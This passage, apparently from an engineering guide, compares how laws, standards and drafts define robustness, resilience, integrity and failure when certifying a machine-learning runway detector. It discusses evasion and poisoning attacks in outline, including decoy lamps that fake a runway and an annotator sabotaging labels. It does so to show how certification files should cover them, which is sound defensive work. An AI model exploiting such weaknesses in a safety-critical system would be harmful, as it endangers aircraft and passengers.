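| Word | Meanings that clash | Kind of mismatch | Consequence for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The cause of an error, or an incorrect internal state | One word for two concepts | One team counts bad outlines and another counts wrong values in the running network, so nobody can add their totals |
| Integrity | Nobody has improperly altered the system, or no attacker has obtained a wrong output | One word for two concepts | A file comparison that shows $\theta$ unchanged passes as evidence against the lamps |
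| Dependability | A justified trust in the service of any system, or one model's low prediction error | Partial overlap | A good test score for the network hides a camera that fogs up or a position program that answers late |
| Robustness | Dependability despite external faults, or a synonym for resilience | Two words for one concept in some papers, two concepts in Laprie | The applicant submits one test on noisy images for two requirements, and nobody tests a repainted runway |
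| Reliability | Performance under stated conditions, or under evolving ones | Partial overlap | A wrong answer in fog thicker than the ODD allows counts against the detector in one file and not in the other |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences from any cause, or *anquan*, which includes security | One word for two concepts | A translated requirement for an "*anquan* assessment" produces a hazard analysis and no threat analysis |

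### Can readers rely on context?

One objection to sorting these terms is that people manage without it. A programmer who hears "there's an error in line 40" knows what to do. Zhao concedes that context may sometimes clear up the confusion within a single mature field, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary relies on context when it refers readers to the source standards. Engineers also have to spend time reading long lists of definitions and keeping them up to date.

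In the literature search by Tambon and colleagues, the word "certification" alone brought up many irrelevant papers, including one on predicting which students would earn a certificate. A thesis on neural networks could match because its author had signed a declaration that began "I certify". A person can dismiss such results at a glance, but the search engines could not filter them out, so the team added transport terms to the search and then sorted the results by hand. An assessor who searches a large certification file for "integrity" will have more trouble, because its different meanings appear in much more similar sentences.

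The same review also uses "certification" in two ways. The introduction defines it as a third party's written assurance that a product meets requirements, and the review finds that no method of certifying machine-learning software in this sense yet existed. The description of the search uses the word for any process that aims to ensure reliability and safety. Only 14 of the 217 papers proposed a direct certification technique, so the total alone gives too optimistic a picture.

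The word "failure" is a more serious case. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* criticises AI researchers for borrowing failure modes and effects analysis, a method that examines how each part can fail and what follows. The method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers have measured the rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design and recur until someone changes it. The paper attributes the problem to divisions between the communities and to knowledge that safety practitioners hold but do not write down. This is a critic's reading of the literature, not a measurement, but it describes how context gets lost when a method moves between fields. The runway network, for example, doesn't wear out, and a failure rate measured at one set of airports may be useless at another.

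Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which the safety argument for an automated vehicle claims a mitigation for every hazard its engineers have identified. An attacker could still get past the signature check on software updates and install one that changes a threshold in the perception system. If the review documents use *anquan* for both safety and security, the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete and never request a threat model. The example is plausible, but it isn't evidence that any reviewers have made this mistake.

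Investigators did not trace an accident to a word in any of these examples, so the case against relying on context is suggestive at best. It is strongest where the reader and writer have different training and can't easily talk to each other. This is often true of a certification file, since safety and security engineers write separate parts of it, translators may work on it, and an assessor may consult it years after the writers have left. The engineer can therefore limit the sorting to words that appear in more than one team's documents or in a claim that the certifier has to accept.

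## Finding the definitions that regulators and standards have fixed

An engineer who has sorted the conflicting terms can choose a meaning only where nobody with authority over the certificate has already chosen one. How firmly a definition binds the applicant depends on the document it appears in. A definition in a law binds everyone the law covers. A definition in a standard binds only applicants who claim to comply with that standard, and only in the edition they name. An authority's guidance describes what its assessors expect, but the authority can revise it. A draft binds nobody, though it is often the best indication of what will become binding in a year or two.

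As of late 2026, most definitions that committees have written specifically for learned components are still guidance or drafts. Definitions from older safety and security engineering are much more settled, but they were not written with learned components in mind.

### The general AI vocabularies

Three texts define robustness, resilience and reliability for AI in any industry. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) is the international standard for AI terminology, and ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) is a vocabulary of trustworthiness. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance that takes several definitions from TS 5723, sometimes with changes.

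| Word | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST's framework, after TS 5723 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Maintaining the level of performance under any circumstances | Maintaining it under a variety of circumstances |
| Resilience | Recovering an operational condition quickly after an incident | Withstanding unexpected adverse events or changes, and degrading safely where necessary |
| Reliability | Consistent intended behaviour and results | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions |

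No camera system can perform equally well under "any circumstances", because fog can hide a runway completely. "A variety of circumstances" is too weak a requirement, because two kinds of weather would satisfy it. A tester cannot apply either definition until the applicant lists the circumstances, and for the runway detector that list is the ODD.

The definitions of resilience differ in how they treat a system that never stops working. Such a system is an excellent example of resilience under NIST's definition, but the ISO/IEC 22989 definition depends on recovery, and the system has had nothing to recover from. The detector that came back into use six weeks after the repainting would meet the ISO/IEC definition only if six weeks counts as "quickly".

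NIST's framework also groups the terms, putting "secure and resilient" under one heading, safety under another, and robustness with validity and reliability. An applicant who divides the certification file by these headings will assign resilience to the security team, perhaps unintentionally.

These texts bind an applicant only when another document incorporates them, and that document may adopt only a few of their definitions. For example, one European draft standard on AI cybersecurity takes its definition of "machine learning" from ISO/IEC 22989, but those of "attack", "integrity" and "availability" from ISO/IEC 27000, the information security vocabulary.

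### One adjective for faults and attacks

The EU AI Act is the most important law to use these words. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines "risk" and "AI system", but the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that it does not clearly define the three properties in Article 15.

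The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page uses "resilient" twice. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which is close to fault tolerance. The same paragraph gives redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, which is close to security. A legal analysis, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), finds that robustness and cybersecurity both demand resilience against disruptions of performance. On that reading, a certifier has to know the cause of a disruption to decide which paragraph applies.

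The lamps in the field fit paragraph 5 well, because a stranger alters the detector's output by exploiting a vulnerability, and the paragraph does not require him to break into anything. The phrase "third parties" is less helpful when the attacker works for the supplier. An annotator who sabotages the outlines on purpose is not obviously a third party, although he may do the same damage as an outsider.

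Fog is hard to classify because, in ordinary speech, it is not an error, a fault or an inconsistency. A team could argue that the wrong corners are an error within the system, or it could rely on the duty in paragraph 1 to perform consistently. Either argument seems sound, but someone has to write it down because the paragraph doesn't mention weather.

Anyone quoting the article should copy from its numbered paragraphs, not from the plain-language summary that opens the Commission's page. In that summary, systems "should be resilient", but the Commission notes that the summary has no legal force.

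### The draft meant to give Article 15 content

The Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that specify what the Act's general terms require. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The draft for paragraph 5, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is forecast to be published on 12 January 2027. According to its cover, it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness, so the Act's two uses of "resilient" are covered in different documents.

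Article 15 treats "adversarial examples or model evasion" as two names for inputs designed to cause a mistake, but the draft defines them separately. An adversarial example is an input with a *small* perturbation that makes the system behave in a very different and unwanted way. Model evasion is an attack in which the attacker can alter the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. The lamps are model evasion but probably not an adversarial example, since two rows of lights are a large change to an image of a dark field. The definition of an adversarial example doesn't require an attacker, so a speck of dirt on the lens could qualify. An applicant who tests only small perturbations may cover adversarial examples but miss model evasion such as the lamps.

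The CEN-CENELEC draft also extends "data poisoning" to data that the system uses while running, whereas NIST's taxonomy of attacks places poisoning at the training stage. The lamps falsify the sensor data, so a strict reader of the draft could classify the attack as poisoning as well as evasion. The draft has separate testing clauses for poisoning and adversarial attacks, so the classification affects which clauses apply.

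The definition of "model flaw" is harder to apply. It covers a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system, but according to a note below it, model flaws exist independently of external attacks. If the network tends to mistake rows of lights for a runway and nobody has exploited this yet, the tendency is a flaw under the note but not under the definition. The note is surely closer to what the drafters want, because a supplier has to find flaws before anyone exploits them.

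In the draft, "control" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary security engineering. The draft's general term is "measure", and a control is a measure that limits the consequences of an attack over time. Encrypting the file that holds $\theta$ would be a control in a traditional security plan but a preventive measure under the draft.

The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity. It covers manipulation of the detector's training images, but an applicant also needs ordinary computer security standards to address the unencrypted laptop.

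### The Cyber Resilience Act and the dates

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) is the EU's law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, which include most hardware and software that can connect to something else. A high-risk AI system that fulfils this law's essential requirements also counts as fulfilling the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that requirement. Although the law's title includes the word "resilience", fulfilling its requirements does not count as fulfilling Article 15's robustness requirement.

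The two Acts also measure risk differently, and the draft standard uses both measures. It takes "risk" from the AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. It adapts "cybersecurity risk" from the Cyber Resilience Act, which combines the probability of an incident with the size of the resulting loss or disruption. A competitor's theft of $\theta$ may cause a large loss but no harm to passengers, while an aircraft crash caused by the lamps would involve great loss and great harm. A file with a single column for "risk" would mix the two scales, so each entry has to specify which one it uses.

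These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and the later date to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted, applies in full from 11 December 2027. A team that starts a long certification project now can reasonably expect to finish it under final definitions, and should leave room in the file to replace the draft ones.

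### Road vehicles: fault or functional insufficiency

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. A camera that works as designed but cannot see through fog has no fault in this sense, so the standard does not cover the resulting hazard.

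ISO published a second document to cover such hazards, first as a specification in 2019 and then as a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. Its central term is *functional insufficiency*, which has two forms. In an insufficiency of specification, the developers' description of what the system should do is incomplete or wrong for some situation. In a performance insufficiency, the description is adequate but the technology cannot meet it. Either can go unnoticed until a *triggering condition*, such as fog, leads to hazardous behaviour. Tambon and colleagues point out that a machine learning system can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended. They also found no strict criteria in the 2019 version for problems such as adversarial examples or inputs unlike the training data.

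The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues classes all of this under "fault". An insufficiency of specification is a specification fault, and a triggering condition corresponds to an activation pattern. "Fault" therefore covers much more in that taxonomy than in ISO 26262. If a supplier tells a car assessor that the team has "analysed all faults", the assessor may take this to mean malfunctions and look elsewhere for the analysis of insufficiencies.

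A learned component makes the line between the two standards hard to draw. Imagine a car that uses the same kind of network to find the edges of its lane, and suppose the network sometimes follows a cycle path. There are several possible explanations:

- The annotators ignored their instructions and outlined cycle paths. This looks like a development fault, which ISO 26262 covers.
- The instructions never mentioned cycle paths. This is an insufficiency of specification, which ISO 21448 covers.
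- The instructions and the outlines were correct, but the network can't tell the two apart at dusk. This is a performance insufficiency, also under ISO 21448.

All three leave the same kind of trace in $\theta$, so nobody can tell them apart by inspecting the finished network. Unless the team keeps the annotators' instructions and a sample of their work, it will not be able to tell which standard the problem falls under.

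ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and AI in road vehicles, eases the difficulty by treating inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components together. It is a publicly available specification, like the first version of ISO 21448, and so ranks below a full standard.

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers security, starting from assets and threat scenarios, while ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. This division is harder to apply to a learned component, because a neural network's tendency to misread certain patterns is a functional insufficiency when a shadow triggers it and a security weakness when someone paints the pattern on the road. The safety or security team may correct the weakness while the other still lists it as open, or each may assume the other is dealing with it. Recording the weakness once, and referring to that entry from both analyses,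 would avoid this.

### Industrial machinery

ISO 26262 is derived from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Many makers of industrial machinery also work from IEC 61508 or from standards derived from it. It defines *safety integrity* as the probability that a safety system performs its safety functions under the stated conditions for a stated period, and engineers grade it in four levels. Safety integrity is unrelated to whether anybody has altered the software, but a machine builder who reads "loss of integrity" in a security report could easily take it for a drop in the safety integrity level.

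ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers can satisfy existing safety standards directly, can do so with additional methods, or cannot do so with any known method. It separately grades how the AI is used, for example whether it makes safety decisions itself or only helps engineers during development. This is useful to a certifier because the applicant must state what the component does before anyone assesses its quality.

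But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it is informative and cannot contain requirements. ISO and IEC therefore began a successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. It has several parts, so an applicant who wants to cite it should check which parts have been published and in what edition.

European machinery law is more helpful about the split between safety and security. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires builders to protect safety-related software and data against both accidental and intentional corruption, so a case can't be excluded because the corruption was deliberate. A false outline deliberately added to a safety component's training data would seem to be covered as clearly as one drawn by mistake.

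### Aviation: firm old words and provisional new ones

The AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through its Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products certified under that regulation. The runway detector's applicant therefore encounters the wording of the AI Act's Article 15 only after the aviation safety agency, EASA, has turned it into aviation rules.

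That work is under way. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its Concept Paper, the guidance it has been giving applicants, and invited comments until 12 August. The additions include reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" with no person present (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still calls that issue "proposed" and lists the first rulemaking proposal but not a second.

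The definitions in Issue 02 of the Concept Paper (March 2024) are probably the best guide to what a European assessor expects until the new rules arrive. EASA does not present them as definitive or detailed guidance, but it can apply them to a particular project through a certification review item, a document recording how the applicant will satisfy the agency on a disputed or novel point.

| Word | EASA's definition in Issue 02 | Effect on the runway detector's file |
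|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Continuing to operate while an error or fault has occurred | Covers fault tolerance, not change |
| Robustness | Maintaining the level of performance under all foreseeable conditions | Includes fog, unfamiliar images and adversarial inputs |
| Reliability | The probability of performing a required function, without failure, under specified conditions for a specified time | Needs the ODD and a length of time |
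| Failure | An occurrence after which a part can no longer function as intended | Awkward where the network never worked, as with new runway markings |
| Integrity | For a system, working correctly on demand; for data, not lost or altered since collection | The lamps violate the first, while $\theta$ keeps the second |
| Outlier | Data outside the range of at least one ODD parameter | Fog thicker than the ODD allows |
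| Novelty | Data inside the ODD as written that a better description would have put outside | A runway with markings that nobody had thought of |

"Novelty" is a useful addition because it provides a term for the case of the repainted runway and implies a remedy. The applicant analyses the case and may then add a parameter to the ODD, such as the type of runway marking. EASA also wants applicants to record data in service so that they can check whether the assumptions behind the ODD still hold.

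EASA's glossary defines neither "fault" nor "error", although its definition of resilience depends on both. The agency took that definition from the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. They observe that the meanings of "fault" and "error" vary by field, use "fault" in Laprie's sense where the chain of causes matters, and use the two words interchangeably elsewhere. An applicant therefore has a reasonable argument for using the 2004 taxonomy to interpret EASA's "resilience", but should get the agency's agreement in writing.

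EASA also departs from its own definition of resilience. Its glossary defines it as continuing to operate after a fault, but its chapter on information security asks for systems that are "resilient and capable of failing safely and securely" under novel attacks, and failing safely is different from continuing to operate. This closely resembles the AI Act's double use of "resilient".

American practice leaves more of the vocabulary to individual projects. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA starts from guidance and terminology, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from applications. The FAA settles new questions in issue papers, each agreed with one applicant. For example, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, described its ODD, training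 data and test results in a white paper, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence would show compliance. The agreement gives Collins a usable meaning for each term, but another company cannot assume those meanings will apply to a runway detector.

### The joint standard and the level it stops at

SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are jointly writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. They have already published a taxonomy, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), but they say it is not intended to offer safety considerations, so it cannot settle what "safe" or "robust" means in a certification file.

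The standard is late. The slides presenting SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe the seventh draft, about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists it among standards in development. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

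The first issue covers supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, which is the kind the runway detector uses. It also goes no higher than level C on the scale that sets how rigorously aviation engineers must develop a component. The scale runs from level A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also not accept learned components at level A or B at first.

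This rules out the runway detector as described so far, because its output steers the autopilot close to the ground, where a wrong answer could destroy the aircraft. The applicant would have to change the design, for instance by showing the calculated position to a pilot who is flying by other means, so that a wrong answer would be only a nuisance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA gives no reduction merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

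SAE International and EUROCAE also leave information security out of the first issue. In July 2025 the working group approved a subgroup to study it, which will first look for gaps. For now, separate documents cover security. EASA's AMC 20-42 describes how to assess the security risks of an aircraft's systems, and the EU's Part-IS rules cover the organisations that design, build and operate aircraft. According to EASA, the two Part-IS regulations apply from 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026. The new AI rules should at least touch on security, because the first objective in their terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is to respond to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 15 and its cybersecurity requirement.

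### Fog and lamps in the aviation files

Suppose the applicant has redesigned the detector as a level C display for the pilot. The table shows how the documents that would then apply treat fog and the deceptive lamps.

| Document | Fog | Lamps |
|---|---|---|
| System safety rules for large aircraft | Yes, as an environmental condition | Only if someone thinks of listing them |
| EASA's Concept Paper, on assurance of the learning process | Yes, under robustness | Yes, as an adversarial case |
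| EASA's Concept Paper, on information security | No | Yes, as evasion |
| AMC 20-42 | No | Unclear |
| ARP6983/ED-324, draft 7 | Yes | Not as a security matter |
| Part-IS | No | Hardly, since the field is nobody's information system |

Several documents place fog in the safety file. The only doubtful case is fog thicker than the ODD allows. The detector is not intended to work in such fog, so its wrong answers there may not count as failures under EASA's definition, though they are still dangerous if the pilot believes them. The applicant can remove this doubt by making it part of the detector's function to recognise such fog and withdraw its answer, because a wrong answer is then plainly a failure.

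AMC 20-42 belongs to a set of changes that address threats from "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on the ground or on board. Setting out the lamps is intentional and unauthorised, but it is debatable whether shining a light at a camera is an electronic interaction. Engineers usually read the industry's airworthiness security standard, ED-202A, as covering forged data but not physical attacks or jamming. The false runway could count as forged data or as a physical attack, since the man places real lamps in a field and the result is false data.

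EASA comes much closer in the Concept Paper. Its definition of evasion includes an example, nearly the same as the case of the lamps, in which someone projects images onto a runway and causes a landing aid to warn the pilot of an object that isn't there. The definition itself uses the term "small perturbations", which doesn't obviously describe a projected image or a row of lamps, but an assessor would probably give more weight to the example. EASA asks the applicant to identify such threats, document how the design deals with them and verify that the measures work. It also lists adversarial cases under robustness, so the lamps fit in two places in the guidance.

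The firmer documents may not cover the lamps. A safety team could follow the system safety rules and the joint standard, a security team could follow AMC 20-42 with a narrow reading of "electronic", and the lamps would appear in neither file. International aerodrome rules do require someone to remove or screen lights that could endanger aircraft, but those rules are meant for lights that confuse pilots, and the detector's supplier does not control who patrols the airfield. The applicant's best course is to raise the lamps with EASA early, ask for a certification review item that assigns them to the security file, and have the safety file cite that entry by number.

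## Choosing a structure for the shared vocabulary

The two teams can handle one event by putting the entry on the lamps in the security file and citing it by number in the safety file. A certification file covers hundreds of events, so the teams also need a rule for where each one belongs and which words describe it. Researchers and officials have proposed six kinds of structure that could supply such a rule. None lets an applicant change a definition that a regulator has fixed. They differ in how they connect the remaining words and how much each team has to give up.

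### Dependability as the umbrella

The most direct approach is to extend one taxonomy until it covers the others. Avižienis and colleagues did this by classifying attacks as faults, so a team using their taxonomy can describe fog, a bad outline and a break-in with the same few words.

Erland Jonsson, a computer engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thought security fit less neatly under this umbrella than the other attributes did. Reliability, availability and safety all describe what a system does to its environment, but security also covers how well the system resists what the environment does to it. His paper *An Integrated Framework for Security and Dependability* therefore splits security in two and sorts every attribute by whether it concerns the environment's effect on the system or the system's effect on the environment.

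On the input side, integrity is the ability to keep faults out, especially intentional ones. On the output side, the attributes depend on who is receiving. Authorised users should receive the service (reliability and availability). Everyone else should receive neither information (confidentiality) nor use of the system (exclusivity). Safety is the absence of catastrophic failures towards either group. The idea goes back to *Security in a Dependability Perspective* (1994), which had already limited security to prevention and moved confidentiality to the system's behaviour.

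Jonsson's example is a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function. When it enters the system, integrity fails. The program may then stay inactive for ever without users noticing anything. If it becomes active and disrupts the service, the integrity failure has led to a reliability failure. But a hardware breakdown could have caused the same disruption. An engineer therefore can't tell from the output alone what happened at the input, and has to assess protection and behaviour separately.

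This split makes some measurements easier. A competitor who obtains $\theta$ and an autopilot that receives wrong corners have both received something they should not have, so engineers can count both as output failures. Jonsson suggests that established reliability methods would work for the output side. Protection at the input needs separate measures.

The drawback is that familiar words change their meaning. In *Towards an Integrated Conceptual Model of Security and Dependability*, Jonsson (2006) urges readers to forget their present understanding of the words, concedes that some appear in both their new and their normal senses, and defends only the concepts, not the terminology. An applicant can't ask an assessor to forget EASA's definition of integrity, which the assessor has to apply. Jonsson also says that the model is high-level and that each special area has to interpret it before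 it is of practical use.

The choice of umbrella concept is also somewhat arbitrary. Jonsson mentions another researcher who did the opposite and put dependability under security. *Proposed Taxonomy and Framework*, from a book on information assurance, puts both under a feedback control system, in which a regulator keeps a system on a desired course.

### Diagrams with links between them

A team can also leave the taxonomies as they are and diagram the connections between them. Flammini and colleagues use class diagrams, a software design notation in which boxes represent concepts and lines represent relations. They draw one diagram for dependability and resilience, one for cybersecurity and one for trustworthy AI, which they divide into robust, lawful and ethical AI. They explain how terms in the AI diagram relate to the older terms in the other two.

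| Term from trustworthy AI | Older term | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Assessability, and through it fault removal and fault forecasting | Engineers who can explain a model's behaviour can assess it, predict failures and investigate accidents |
| Interpretability | Usability | People who supervise the system have to understand its output |
| Privacy | Confidentiality | Privacy is confidentiality from a legal perspective |
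| Robustness | Reliability, safety, security and fault tolerance | Robustness seems to combine them, but has no formal definition |
| Non-discrimination, proportionality | None | Flammini and colleagues found these hard to connect to anything |

The link from explainability to fault removal is probably the most useful for a certifier. Suppose a law or a customer requires the runway detector to be explainable. The supplier might produce pictures that mark which parts of each image most influenced the network. Alone, these pictures show only that the supplier made an effort. If engineers used them to discover that the network relied on rows of lights, and then retrained it, the pictures contributed to fault removal. A certifier can then ask whether the retraining worked.

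Fairness has no such link, except where it concerns private data, which Flammini and colleagues connect to confidentiality. They observe that the older taxonomies did not deal with bias and ethical dilemmas because they were not written about systems that make important decisions on their own. Suppose most of the training images come from large airports, and the detector withdraws its answer three times as often at small ones. If the detector stays within its limits at every airport, it is dependable everywhere. Someone may still object that remote communities get a worse service, and no attribute of dependability covers that objection, so the file needs a separate heading for it.

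This structure is easy to introduce because the diagrams let each community keep its own words, but a connection can mean several things. "Associated with" might mean that explainability is part of assessability, is the same thing, or merely contributes to it. Flammini and colleagues also place interpretability under robust AI, explainability under lawful AI and transparency under ethical AI, although they regard all three as views of the same issue. An applicant working through the diagram box by box could prepare three sets of evidence when one would be enough.

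The same duplication appears where research topics are matched to the assurance objectives of a working group on autonomous systems. One objective, that the system tolerates adversarial attempts to disrupt its computation, appears under both threat mitigation and intelligent cybersecurity. A team that uses linked diagrams should therefore give each objective one main position and make every other mention a cross-reference.

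### Starting from the loss

The structures described so far sort events by their causes or by the attributes they affect. A team can instead begin with what it cannot afford to lose. STPA-Sec does this by extending STPA, a method of hazard analysis, to security. For the original design of the runway detector, in which the autopilot steers by the detector's output, the analysis would go roughly as follows:

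1. List the losses. People die, or the aircraft is destroyed.
2. List the states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as the aircraft descending towards ground that is not the runway.
3. Draw who or what controls the aircraft and what information each controller receives. The autopilot controls the steering and receives its information from the position program.
4. Find the commands that would be dangerous, including a missing, late or prolonged command. A turn towards a false runway is one.
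5. Ask how each dangerous command could come about, whether by accident or on purpose.

The team considers attackers only at the last step, together with other causes such as fog and bad labels. By then it knows which commands are dangerous, so it can write a rule that covers causes nobody has thought of. For example, the autopilot must not follow a position that an independent source contradicts.

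Security-informed safety starts from an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a claimed property, in this case safety. Zhao reports that Bloomfield and colleagues developed the approach to examine how security affects existing safety cases, and summed it up as "if it is not secure, it is not safe". This means that a security problem can be a defeater, a reason why the argument for safety fails. Zhao stresses that the slogan does not make safety and security the same concept. The British authority for protective security has since advised that a safety case that ignores security is incomplete.

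*Assurance of open systems dependability* turns this into a template for road transport. It combines an existing model of dependability for open systems with claims, arguments and evidence, so that each new project can start from a generic security-informed safety case. A template for camera-based landing could include the claim that the aircraft never follows a false runway, and a standing question about who might want it to follow one.

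Working from losses also makes the team look at how its protective measures affect each other. Safety and security measures can interact in four ways:

| Interaction | Meaning | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | One measure works only if another does | The coordinate check protects the aircraft only if nobody can alter the stored coordinates |
| Reinforcing | One measure serves both purposes | A digital signature on $\theta$ reveals tampering and also a file damaged in copying |
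| Conflicting | One measure weakens the other | Shutting the detector down at the first sign of tampering removes guidance in the last seconds of a landing |
| Independent | Neither affects the other | A heater keeps the lens clear, and a lock protects the supplier's server room |

Conflicts are the most urgent to find because each team can be right by its own standards. Zhao gives remote diagnostic interfaces and emergency maintenance passwords as examples of safety mechanisms that create new openings for attackers. Conditional cases are easier to overlook because nothing appears wrong until the supporting measure changes. Zhao also cites a systematic review that found that research concentrates on how security affects safety and still lacks explicit models of how each affects the other. The four types work best as a checklist for pairs of measures.

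An analysis that starts from losses can miss any loss the team leaves off its initial list. If the list contains only deaths and damage, the analysis will omit the theft of $\theta$ by a competitor. The method also provides few terms for causes. The team still needs these terms because different causes require different people to do different work, such as retraining a network or patrolling a field.

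### A vocabulary that a computer can check

In computing, an ontology is a set of concepts and relations written precisely enough for a program to reason with them. A metamodel specifies which kinds of elements a model may contain and how they may connect. Unlike a class diagram on paper, both allow software to reject an entry that breaks the rules.

Flammini and colleagues describe three metamodels or modelling profiles. The first covers the resilience of systems that combine computers and physical equipment, from technical to organisational aspects, and builds on STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. The second, from the European project AMADEOS, covers how systems of systems evolve over time, the unplanned behaviour that emerges from the whole, and dependence between the parts. The third, SecAM, combines dependability and cybersecurity concepts so that engineers can calculate results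 from a model of critical infrastructure. The AMADEOS approach would probably suit the repainted runway best, because the airport, the airline and the supplier are separate organisations that change at their own pace.

The benefit for certification is that the team can turn a rule about the file into a query. For example, it might require every external fault to have an owner:

$$\forall e\,\big(\text{ExternalFault}(e)\rightarrow \exists p\;\text{OwnedBy}(e,p)\big)$$

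Here $e$ is an entry in the file and $p$ is a person. If someone records the lamps and nobody accepts responsibility for them, a program can list the entry the same night. The team needs a checker that treats a missing owner as a mistake. Many ontology languages treat a missing fact as unknown, not as false, so a program that follows this convention won't report the lamps, because they may have an owner who isn't recorded.

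Software can find contradictions and omissions, but it will accept a poor definition if it is consistent. If the team defines integrity as the absence of changes to stored files, a search for integrity violations will never return the lamps. Someone also has to maintain the ontology, and an assessor who can't use the software needs a readable copy.

### Definitions that two sides negotiate

A negotiated glossary has less structure than an ontology but more authority. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* began with 65 terms. For each term, the experts listed any European and American definitions they had, the sources, and the definition they had agreed on. They chose terms needed for a risk-based approach to AI and useful for cooperation between the two sides. They did not aim for complete harmonisation, and they left out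 terms that legislators were still defining.

Printing the definitions side by side makes clashes easy to see. For example, the European definition of "adversarial machine learning" described an input designed to make a model fail, while the American definition described the practice of designing and studying algorithms that resist attack. The first edition simply joined the two definitions.

For the second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council invited comments for four weeks in late 2023 and received 34 contributions. The experts gave special attention to proposals that came with an authoritative reference. They added 13 terms and amended 24, including "adversarial machine learning", which now refers only to the field.

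A small change in wording can determine which cases a definition covers. The first edition defined data poisoning as occurring when "malicious users inject false training data". This does not clearly cover an annotator at the supplier who maliciously redraws correct outlines, because the annotator may not count as a user and may not have injected anything. The second edition refers to malicious actors who modify training data, which clearly covers the annotator.

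Twenty-four of the original 65 terms received no comments, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. That is possible, but people may also have had no strong interest in those terms, so a certification team that circulates a draft glossary should ask each group to approve every entry.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how one organisation can adopt another's glossary. In 2022, Emelia Probasco compared the US defence department's five principles for AI with the terms in a draft of NIST's risk management framework. She sorted the terms into three groups:

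- The department should keep "responsible" and "traceable", because they express duties that belong to military command and training.
- It should adapt "reliable", "governable" and "equitable" to NIST's reliability, safety and management of bias.
- It should adopt six terms that its principles lacked or only implied, among them accuracy, robustness and interpretability.

A certification team can use the same three groups to compare its own terms with those of a supplier or regulator. Probasco objects to the department's use of "reliable" as an umbrella term for safety, security and effectiveness. She argues that engineers have to verify these separately, and that the definition lost the ordinary engineering meaning of reliability, which is consistent performance over time. She gives the example of a system that recognises missile carriers correctly 99.99% of the time when new but only 98%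 of the time later. Under the broad definition, nobody is specifically responsible for noticing the decline.

### Separate vocabularies with an agreed boundary

The least ambitious structure lets each team keep its own vocabulary and standardizes only the terms the teams exchange. Zhao describes one such approach, Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework. They found that safety and security assurance are hard to combine partly because the two professions differ in their processes, information, language and philosophy. Their framework therefore keeps the two activities relatively independent and adds points where the teams exchange the information each needs.

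For the runway detector, a list of boundary terms could be very short:

| Term | Meaning that both teams use |
|---|---|
| Wrong position | A calculated position that differs from the aircraft's true position by more than the agreed limit, whatever the cause |
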